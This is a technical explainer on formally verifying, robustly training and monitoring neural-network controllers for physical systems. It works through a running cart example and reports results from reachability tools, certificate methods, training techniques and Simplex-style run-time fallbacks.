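Suppose the cart starts within 10 centimetres of the centre, the sensor offset lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the motor gain lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Offset and gain may change at every step. The simplest shape for bounding the cart's position is an interval. Readings lie between −0.15 and 0.15, so the command is at most 0.045 in size and the motor moves the cart by at most 1.2 × 0.045 = 0.054. The slope of the track carries the cart out to at most 0.11. Interval arithmetic adds these two worst cases, which gives a bound of 0.164. The bounds after the next two steps are 0.257 and 0.435, and the second exceeds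 the cart's limit of 0.3.

This is a false alarm, because a cart at 0.1 has a reading of at least 0.05, so the motor always pushes it back towards the centre. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the position in 1.1x and the position in the reading as unrelated numbers.

Keeping them together removes the problem. Near the centre the network returns 0.3 times the reading, so

next x = (1.1 − 0.3b)x − 0.3b·e.

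The cart gets farthest from the centre when the motor is weakest, and the limit is then 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.098. The resulting set fits inside the starting set, so the same step applies again and the cart can never leave the starting set. Repeating the step shrinks the set towards a limit of 0.012/0.14 = 0.086. A cart with a gain of 0.8 and an offset of 0.05 comes to rest there, so no valid limit could be lower.

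### Shapes that keep related errors together

A zonotope is a shape that writes each quantity as a centre plus a sum of shared error terms. For the cart, x = 0.1p and e = 0.05q, where p and q lie between −1 and 1. With a gain of 1, the command is 0.03p + 0.015q and the next position is

0.11p − (0.03p + 0.015q) = 0.08p − 0.015q,

which is at most 0.095 in size. Intervals would give 0.155, because they can't subtract one p term from the other.

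When a gain is uncertain, the analysis must multiply two uncertain quantities, the gain and its input. An ordinary zonotope encloses the product by adding a new, independent error term, while a polynomial zonotope keeps the product itself. A Taylor model also keeps a polynomial, usually in the starting state, and adds a small interval to bound everything the polynomial leaves out. It suits plants described by differential equations.

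| Enclosure | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.164 | 0.257 | 0.435 | Grows without limit |
| Zonotope | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.129 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.086 |

The last two rows rely on knowing that the network equals 0.3y near the centre. A program has to work that out from the separate units, and each ReLU has a kink. Linear relaxation encloses the kink between two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

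αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the verifier α,β-CROWN substitutes such lines backwards through a network. The resulting limits on the command are linear functions of the reading, so they preserve the command's connection with the position. For the cart's first step, the best choice of α gives a limit of 0.110. If the program then splits the readings at zero, each unit stays either on or off throughout each half, so the lines become exact and the limit falls to 0.098. Splitting and bounding again in this way is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

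### Why the shapes grow with time

Each step starts from the previous shape, so it carries forward any unreachable states in that shape and may add more. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early closed-loop methods often had large errors of this kind.

Rotation is a common cause of overestimated reachable sets. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step without growing. An axis-aligned box around the turned square has to be 1.41 times as wide, and the next step turns that larger box. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the square. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that describes each reachable set as a box. CLIPPER took 79 seconds for a steered vehicle whose heading rotates the set, while CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13.

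One remedy is to bound several steps together, which preserves the dependencies between them. Another is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 12 variables, splitting the range of each in two gives 4,096 pieces, and splitting it in ten gives a trillion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backwards from a target set of states, which can shorten the part of the run that the forward analysis must cover.

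### Certificates that hold for all time

A Lyapunov certificate is a function V of the state that works like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step within some region. If the system also can't leave that region, every run that starts there approaches the target.

For the cart with a perfect sensor, V = x² is a Lyapunov function. Anywhere on the track, the command is between 0.3 and 0.4 times the position. With gains from 0.8 to 1.2, each step then multiplies the position by between 0.62 and 0.86, so x² falls by at least 26 percent.

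With a sensor offset of up to 5 centimetres, the cart may settle away from the centre, so x² can't fall everywhere. But it still falls whenever the cart is more than 8.6 centimetres from the centre. This proves that a cart starting anywhere within its limit stays within it and approaches the 8.6-centimetre band.

For a larger system, an engineer proposes a V, often a second neural network, and a verifier checks it. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the verifier examines every state in a box. Each state must either have V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts it outside the region of interest, or lead to a next state that is still in the box and where V is lower by a set fraction. The next state must be in the box because the verifier hasn't checked any states outside it. If every state passes, the region where V is below ρ is safe for all time. A failed check doesn't prove that the controller is unstable,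 since a different V might work.

The same verifier can check contraction as well as barrier certificates, which prove that a system stays in a safe set, but not that it settles. The systems are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes safety certificates for nine control tasks, with two to six state variables.

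Quadratic constraints offer another way to prove stability. They replace the network with inequalities that it satisfies, as LipSDP does when it bounds a Lipschitz constant. For the cart with a perfect sensor, the command u lies between 0.3x and 0.4x, so

(u − 0.3x)(0.4x − u) ≥ 0.

With a gain of 1, the next position is 1.1x − u, and ordinary algebra gives

(1.1x − u)² + 16(u − 0.3x)(0.4x − u) = 0.64x² − 15(u − 0.3x)².

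The second term on the left is never negative, and the right side is at most 0.64x², so the square of the position falls by at least 36 percent at every step. A semidefinite program finds multipliers such as the 16, and can search for a quadratic V at the same time.

This proof covers every controller that satisfies the inequality, not just the cart's network. This makes the proof simple, but it can fail for a good network if a worse controller also satisfies the inequality. Li and colleagues add that semidefinite methods usually scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

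### What the tools could prove in 2026

The yearly ARCH competition has a category for closed loops with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) compared four tools on 12 systems with 2 to 12 state variables. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table gives the time each tool took to prove that a system met its requirement.

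| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
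| Double pendulum, wider limits | 4 | Not stated | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Not stated | Only for fewer starts | Not proved | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes. It took 0.12 seconds for the cruise control, but reported results for only five of the systems.

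A proof can be difficult even when the system has few state variables. The pole on a cart has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps in which errors can accumulate. CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40 percent as wide as the required ones, which in four dimensions is 2.6 percent of the required volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the trouble with docking to its nonlinear speed limit. The small margin below that limit at the start probably adds to it. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft can be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach did prove safety in about 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

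The tools also found real violations. Three of them showed that an aircraft controller breaks its requirement. A double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" also breaks its requirement, although its limits were tighter than those of the one labelled "less robust".

The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the 2025 problems. CLIPPER computed usable results for 10 of 12 instances, more than any other tool, but none of the tools solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

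### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes how the solver Reluplex checked a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which later researchers adopted as a benchmark. This version has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which take five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and score five possible turn advisories.

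The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition organised by Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. Many older problems no longer separate good tools from weak ones, so another benchmark in that competition uses ACAS Xu networks rewritten as equivalent networks that are harder to verify.

These checks cover only a single advisory, not the flight that follows. A 2022 paper, cited in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), analysed the closed loop and found that the compressed networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype were unsafe.

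The ARCH competition includes a related closed loop, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. For a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved the requirement at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. For a pilot who always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, the requirement held only at 19.5. The tools computed each result in less than half a second.

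Both cases used the same networks, so checking the networks alone could not have revealed this difference. The violations occur at least 15 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, so they aren't near-collisions in themselves.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about the closed loop holds only for the model of the plant it uses. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues certifies a controller for a quadrotor, but replaces the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the certificate applies only to the imitation. To extend it to the quadrotor, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the imitation and the quadrotor's dynamics and include it in the proof as a disturbance.

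Whether a controller meets its requirement can also depend on the timing of its commands. Three ARCH tools proved that a single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. With the same network and pendulum, immrax, which models the network as responding continuously, found a violation.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a chip calculates with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because small tolerances had allowed two tools to give opposite answers and both be counted correct. They acknowledge that results very close to a limit may still depend on the software that runs the network. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers. Requiring a small positive margin is therefore safer than proving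 only that the margin is above zero.

Finally, the stated ranges must cover actual use. In the fleet with a mean gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the gains of 32 percent of motors fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The proof for that range therefore limits the failure probability to only 32 percent, although the true figure is 0.135 percent. Extending the proof to gains from 0.4 to 1.6, which the cart also tolerates, lowers the limit to 0.27 percent. An engineer should choose the ranges from field data before starting the proof, even if narrower ranges would be easier to verify.

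### Controllers that see through a camera

All of these proofs need a formula for what the controller measures. For the cart, the formula is x + e, but no simple formula turns an aircraft's position into a camera image, which also depends on shadows, weather and dirt.

One approach calculates the images directly from a detailed three-dimensional scan. A benchmark in the competition run by Ladner and colleagues does this for indoor scenes, but turns the camera by only about 0.00025 degrees. The smallest camera turn in LIBERO-RIG was 8,000 times larger.

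Another approach is to train a generative model to produce an image for each state, then verify this model together with the controller and plant. Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary the image through random inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that these inputs have no direct physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them doesn't correspond to clearly defined conditions. Their model instead uses physical quantities such as lighting. The model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) produces only one image per state, which makes it easier to verify but leaves out real changes in lighting and weather.

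Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A similarity of 1 means that the generated images are identical to those from the driving simulator.

| Image model and verifier | Similarity | Proved safe | Failing | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier verifier | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
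| Greyscale GAN, new verifier | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with physical inputs, new verifier | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The number of failing cells mostly reflects the car's physical limits. The car can slow down by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32 percent of the starting conditions.

The only complete result is for the image model that resembles the simulator least. For the colour result, the researchers also had to change the controller. Its original network for estimating distance uses attention, which is hard to bound, so they replaced it with a convolutional network whose average error is more than twice as large. In 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no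 formal guarantee connects their image model to a real camera.

An engineer can avoid modelling images by treating the camera and the network that interprets its images as a sensor with a bounded error. The proof then covers every error up to the bound, whatever causes it. With gains from 0.8 to 1.2, for example, the cart stays within its limit for any reading error up to 17.5 centimetres, even if the error changes at every step. The engineer must still check on real images how often the error exceeds the bound.

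If 3,000 independent images contain no error above 17.5 centimetres, the zero-failure rule limits the share of larger errors to 0.1 percent. A cart that takes 1,000 images a day could still have about one such error a day. Camera errors also tend to come in runs, like those caused by the afternoon shadow in the taxiing tests, so the engineer should include such conditions and count separate occasions instead of individual images.

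## Training and designing controllers with bounded sensitivity

If a proof or a search shows that a controller tolerates too little variation, the engineer has to change the design. Five methods act on the controller itself, and engineers often combine them.

| Method | Suits | Assurance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the simulator during training | Quantities known to be uncertain, such as mass or friction | Test results | Less precision at the nominal point |
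| Train against an adversary | Unpredictable pushes | Test results | Unstable training, cautious control |
| Penalise abrupt commands | Commands that shake or wear out the machine | Test results | Weak reactions if the penalty is too strong |
| Fix each layer's Lipschitz constant | Small systems that need a proof | Proved limit on the network's sensitivity | Fewer possible controllers |
| Copy a robust predictive controller | Plants with a good model and few state variables | Closed-loop guarantee, if the constants are right | Millions of training points, narrower limits |

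### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's physical parameters from one training run to the next. The engineer chooses a distribution ρ for the parameters ξ, and training looks for the network weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = average, over ξ drawn from ρ, of the expected total reward in simulator ξ.

A wider ρ covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and can make the controller overcautious, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

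Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured this trade-off on a real 44-gram quadcopter. They trained small networks in simulation to command the four motors directly. At full strength, the training varied mass by up to 10 percent, and inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20 percent. It also shifted the centre of gravity by up to 1 centimetre and tilted the measured attitude by up to 15 degrees. They scaled all these ranges by a common factor and compared how well the resulting controllers hovered.

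| Controller | Mean distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no randomisation | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| Network, half ranges | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| Network, full ranges | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| Network, 1.5 times the ranges | 71 mm | 0.055 |
| Conventional PID controller | 28 mm | 0.023 |

Without randomisation, the quadcopter flew level and stable, but mostly at the wrong height. Gräfe and colleagues suspect that small errors in the modelled mass and thrust caused this. The PID controller hovered closest to the target, perhaps because it also responds to the accumulated error. Each figure comes from a hover of only a few seconds, and the researchers did not retune the reward for each randomisation range. They recommend ranges of 10 to 20 percent for mass, inertia, motor response and thrust.

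Tests in the nominal simulator may not show that randomisation is necessary. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a controller trained without randomisation survived about as often in simulation as the others, but on the real bicycle such controllers caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

Measuring the machine first reduces the variation that training has to cover. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends randomising only around what remains uncertain and keeping related parameters consistent, so that a heavier payload, for example, raises both mass and inertia. The engineer should then test the controller on settings that training left out. Engineers still usually tune the ranges by hand, according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), and mild randomisation sometimes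 works better than heavy randomisation.

Existing theory is of little help with this choice. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* notes that the known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality assume a finite set of possible actions. These bounds therefore don't apply to a motor that accepts any voltage.

### Training against an adversary

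A good average can hide a bad result under one condition. Adversarial training therefore adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to disturb the plant as harmfully as it can while the controller learns to resist:

minimise over controllers the maximum over adversaries of the expected total cost.

A simplified cart shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose the controller has a single slope k and a perfect sensor, so that each step multiplies the cart's distance from the centre by |1.1 − bk|. Wear can lower the motor gain b from 1 to 0.4. Training could minimise the square of this factor for a new motor (b = 1), on average over all the gains, or for the worst gain.

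| Training goal | Slope k | Share left, new motor | Share left, worn motor (b = 0.4) | Worst effect of a varying sensor error e, new motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New motor only | 1.10 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.1e |
| Average over gains | 1.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 2.4e |
| Worst gain | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.0e |

As the slope rises, the cart with a worn motor settles faster, but the cart with a new motor settles more slowly and reacts more to sensor noise, so no choice of k is best for both.

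Adversarial training has a further problem, because the adversary can always raise the cost by pushing harder. The pushes may become so large that the controller learns nothing useful. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead use the ratio

total cost / total squared size of the pushes.

The adversary now gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared size of its pushes. Doubling every push quadruples the squared size, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. The ratio of cost to squared size can also rise because the squared size shrinks, which might favour a very weak adversary. Lee and Lee add a constant to the denominators in the training update, which should reduce the incentive to push weakly.

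Lee and Lee tested the method on two simulated pendulums. On the double pendulum, it had the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force level, including one outside the range allowed in training. It also had the lowest cost in 8 of 9 combinations of changed masses, although the training never varied the masses. Its advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum. The ratio resembles one from classical robust control that engineers bound for every possible disturbance. Lee and Lee acknowledge that training against one adversary does not guarantee such a bound.

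### Penalising abrupt commands

Learned controllers often send commands that jump back and forth, which wears out motors and wastes energy. A simple remedy is to penalise the difference between successive commands:

P = average of ‖π(yₜ₊₁) − π(yₜ)‖².

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS, a method that adds this penalty with a weight that rises steadily from zero during training. The controller can therefore learn to do the task first and then learn to do it smoothly.

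Other methods penalise the response to every small change in the measurements, which also suppresses responses the task needs, while P restricts only the changes that occur as the plant moves. If two states can lead to the same next state, P also pulls both commands towards the command for that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the commands for such pairs is at most 2P. This is an average over states visited in training, so it doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant.

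The experiments used two training algorithms on five simulated tasks. The table shows some of the results without sensor noise. The roughness score measures rapid variation in the commands, and the LipsNet++ method limits the network's slope in all directions.

| Task and algorithm | No smoothing: reward, roughness | CATS: reward, roughness | LipsNet++: reward, roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, PPO | 1,411, 1.46 | 2,973, 0.13 | 2,297, 0.27 |
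| Hopping robot, PPO | 2,658, 1.16 | 3,002, 0.22 | 1,878, 0.54 |
| Two-legged walker, PPO | 3,510, 1.68 | 4,071, 0.41 | 2,344, 0.99 |
| Two-legged walker, SAC | 4,189, 1.27 | 4,714, 0.42 | 4,419, 1.09 |

CATS gave smoother commands and a higher average reward than no smoothing in all ten combinations, although many of the reward gains were smaller than the reported spread. LipsNet++ lowered the reward on four of the five tasks with PPO.

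Stronger smoothing can still reduce performance. In a driving simulator, *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14.7, compared with 3.2 for an older penalty method, CAPS. But cars using CAPS reached their destinations more often.

The penalty can't replace a good reward. A cart with a perfect sensor and a network slope of 0.1 would never move, so its penalty would be zero, but that slope is too low to keep the cart on its track if the sensor has any constant offset.

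### Building a fixed bound into the network

Penalties reduce sensitivity but do not bound it. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) contrasts penalties with architectural methods, which change the network itself. One such method builds the network from 1-Lipschitz layers.

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if a change is never larger when it leaves the layer than when it entered. The simplest way to build one is to let training adjust any matrix M, but to use

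W = M/‖M‖

as the layer's weights. The norms of a chain of these layers multiply to 1, so the whole chain is also 1-Lipschitz. To give the whole network a different bound γ, the engineer multiplies both its input and its final output by √γ:

√γ × 1 × 1 × … × 1 × √γ = γ.

Training can then adjust every M freely, and the network's Lipschitz constant never exceeds γ.

The bound may leave the network less responsive than intended. The cart's controller has a true constant of 0.9, but if the engineer normalises its two layers in this way and sets γ to 0.9, its slopes fall from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.14 and 0.43. With a sensor offset of 5 centimetres, the cart would then come to rest 17 centimetres from the centre instead of 7.5. Retraining could recover some of this responsiveness, but no network with one hidden layer of this type can reproduce the original controller unless γ is at least 1.5.

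Other 1-Lipschitz layers use more of the sensitivity that the bound allows. In an orthogonal layer, the matrix stretches all directions equally, except those lost when the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. A sandwich layer places the activation function between two matrices and limits the sensitivity of all three together.

In July 2026, Wei and colleagues used sandwich layers to train a controller together with a robust control Lyapunov function V. V is a Lyapunov certificate whose value falls under every disturbance up to a stated size, except in a small ball around the target, as with the certificate for the cart with a sensor offset.

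The fixed bound also makes V easier to verify. To show that V is positive throughout a box of states, the verifier computes V at the centre and subtracts γ times the distance to a corner. If the result is positive, the whole box passes; otherwise the verifier splits it. Wei and colleagues also derive limits on the second and third derivatives of V, which let the verifier use larger boxes. Limiting the slope of V is only a mild restriction, because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function.

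The controller can't be scaled down in the same way, because it must exert enough force to stabilise the plant. Wei and colleagues therefore set its bound at or slightly above the norm of a conventional linear controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). In the table, the proved region is the share of the state range in which the system is certain to stay. These figures are for the smallest network for V.

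| System | State variables | Controller's bound | Proved region, LQR | Proved region, new method | Time to check that V falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 38 | 23% | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 3 | 51% | 62% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 12.5 | 0.12% | 40% | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 84 | 0.19% | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 24 | Not reported | Not reported | 8 min |
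| Robot arm | 8 | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 9.5 h |

A controller with bounded sensitivity can still be very sensitive. With a bound of 84, an error of 0.01 in one state variable could change the force on the pole's cart by up to 0.84 newtons. The proofs assume that the controller knows the exact state, and Wei and colleagues leave measurement noise to a separate filter. The disturbances are also modest, reaching at most 0.4 newton-metres for the pendulum, whose motor can supply 15.

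The time needed for checking limits the method to small systems. Halving the bound on V shortened the check for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for much larger systems.

### Copying a predictive controller within a proved error

Model predictive control uses a plant model to plan the next N commands within stated limits, carries out the first, then plans again from the new state. Robust versions come with proofs of safety and stability, but planning at every step can be too slow for a small chip. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (October 2026) train a network to copy the planner and show when the same guarantees hold for the network.

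They treat the network's error as a disturbance. Suppose its command always lies within ε of the planner's. Let L_u be the largest change in the next state per unit of change in the command, and L the largest change per unit of change in the current state. Each wrong command then moves the next state by at most L_u·ε, and every later step multiplies that error by at most L. After n steps the total is at most

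L_u·ε·(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = L_u·ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

The planner tightens its limits by this amount, so the real system stays within the original limits even if the planned one reaches the tightened ones. It also keeps its own commands at least ε inside their limits.

The uncontrolled cart has L = 1.1 and L_u = 1. For ε = 0.01, the tightening is 0.16 metres after 10 steps and 0.57 metres after 20. The cart's limit is 0.3 metres, so the planning horizon can be at most 14 steps. This bound is pessimistic because the formula ignores corrections along the way. If feedback shrank each error to 0.8 of its size at every step, the total error would never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 metres. Alsmeier and colleagues mention adding such feedback to the planner but leave the analysis to future work.

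The remaining task is to prove that the error really is at most ε. Take any state and the nearest training point, a distance d away. Between the two, the planner's command changes by at most L_MPC·d and the network's by at most L_NN·d, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. If the two commands differ by at most ε_D at the training points, then

error ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)·d + ε_D.

Every state must therefore lie within (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) of a training point.

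Meeting this condition takes a lot of data. Covering a four-dimensional cube of side 2 to within 0.01 along each axis takes 100 points per axis, spaced 0.02 apart, or 10⁸ in total. The corners of each grid cell are then a Euclidean distance of 0.02 from its centre. Reducing that distance to 0.01 takes 16 times as many points, or 1.6 billion. In six dimensions, even the coarser grid needs 10¹² points.

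Alsmeier and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor. Every half minute, the controller adjusts the concentration of one feed to keep four other concentrations between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the command's range. With ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which required 6,417,883 points. They enforced the bound L_NN by limiting the network's weights during training.

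They then ran the planner and the network from 100 starting states for 160 steps each, and neither broke a limit. The network's largest error was 0.00086, 58 times smaller than allowed. The network computed a command in 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the planner.

This speed comes with a narrower operating range. With the reactor's constants and an allowance for outside disturbances, by the last steps of the plan the formula removes about 0.05 from each end of a range 0.4 wide, or a quarter of the total. For a drone moving vertically with a 30-step plan, the tightening removes 31 percent of the altitude range and 37 percent of the speed range.

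The reactor's guarantee also depends on constants that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated. They took L_MPC from the largest slope of the planner measured at 10,000 states, so the true value may be higher. Because the network matched its training data to within 0.0014, closer than the required 0.01, the error bound would still hold if the true L_MPC were as high as 4.6. But the planner's command may change abruptly where a different limit starts to restrict the plan. The theorem requires a nearby training point on the same side of that change, which a dense grid alone does not ensure.

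### Variations nobody thought of

A common objection to robust training is that it prepares the controller only for the variations included in training. Suppose a technician replaces the cart's worn motor with one 40 percent stronger than the original. The controller trained for the worst gain between 0.4 and 1 now multiplies the cart's distance by 1.1 − 1.4 × 1.57 = −1.1 at every step, so the cart swings wider and wider. The controller trained only on a new motor still works, with a factor of −0.44. In this case, training for wear made the cart less tolerant of a stronger motor.

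Changing a simulator's parameters may not reproduce every effect that matters. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that changing these parameters has the same effect as adding certain torques at the joints. The simulator's equations limit which torques this can produce, and may leave out effects such as flexible gears. The researchers therefore used small networks with random weights to generate extra torques that depend on the robot's state, and drew new weights for each training run.

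They compared this method with ordinary randomisation on a humanoid robot that weighs about 100 kilograms.

| Test | Ordinary randomisation | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success within ordinary training ranges | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Simulated success with wider ranges | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Simulated speed with springy joints (target 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Real robot on a soft gym mat | Every controller fell | No controller fell |

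Neither method had included springy joints in training. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the ordinary controllers were already slow with normal joints, at 0.42 metres per second against 0.83. On the laboratory floor, the real robot followed commands about equally well with both methods.

Using random torques only partly answers the objection, because Cha and colleagues still had to choose the largest torque, and they varied the command delay separately. Training on altered images had a similar limit in LIBERO-RIG, where it did not help with calibration faults. A fixed Lipschitz constant holds even for readings that nobody anticipated, but it limits only the network's response, not the plant's response to it.

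### Changing the machine instead

The engineer can also change the body or the sensors. In *Morphology dictates learnability in neural controllers* (2019), Powers, Grindle and colleagues studied a small simulated robot that steers towards a light using two sensors and two adjustable weights. They tried 6,561 sensor layouts, each with 14,641 settings of the weights, and counted the settings that worked for all four positions of the light. The usual symmetrical layout had one such setting. The best layout, which was asymmetrical, had 57, even though the researchers had tuned the rest of the robot for the symmetrical one.

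A good controller is easier to find when more settings of its weights work. If those settings lie close together, the robot may also be less sensitive to small errors in the weights, but Powers and colleagues did not measure that. In *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021), layouts that scored higher on counts of working settings took less effort to train, and optimising the layout and controller together worked better than optimising the controller alone. Both results come from a very simple simulated robot, so they are weak evidence about larger machines.

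For the cart, changing the sensor layout can remove a source of error. Suppose the engineer mounts one distance sensor at each end of the track, and heat makes both read too high by e. If each end is a distance ℓ from the centre, the readings are ℓ + x + e and ℓ − x + e. Half their difference is x, so the shared offset cancels without any change to the network. If only one sensor drifts, the error is e/2. The engineer has to pay for a second sensor, which can also fail.

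## Monitors, safety filters and fallback controllers in operation

Better training and sensors widen the range of conditions a controller tolerates, but a machine in use can still leave that range. In the fleet with a mean motor gain of 1, about one cart in 740 eventually runs off its track. In run-time assurance, software checks the learned controller during operation and corrects or replaces its commands if necessary. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues for using it on aircraft because engineers can't trace any of a learned component's code to a design requirement, so the usual software checks can't rule out unintended behaviour.

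### Switching to a fallback in time

The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1994, has three parts: a learned controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler and separately verified fallback controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two sends commands to the actuators. The switching rule is the hardest part to design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022).

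The rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can still bring the system to safety without breaking the requirement on the way. Suppose the cart's fallback has its own accurate sensor and a small backup motor that can move the cart by at most 2 centimetres per step. From a position x to the right of the centre, the best it can achieve is

next x = 1.1x − 0.02,

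which is less than x only if x is below 0.2. The backup motor can therefore bring the cart back from anywhere less than 20 centimetres from the centre. At 21 centimetres the cart drifts outwards even with the backup motor at full power, and it crosses the 30-centimetre limit at step 25. If the monitor waits until the cart is at 25 centimetres, the cart is still inside its limit, but it will cross it 8 steps later whatever the fallback does.

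Switching at 20 centimetres can be too late. If the network wrongly returns zero when the cart is at 19 centimetres, the next position is 20.9. The monitor should therefore predict the next position from each command and reject unsafe commands before the motor carries them out. A monitor that checks only the current position has to switch much earlier, at 3.2 centimetres if a fault could produce a command of 0.165 in the wrong direction.

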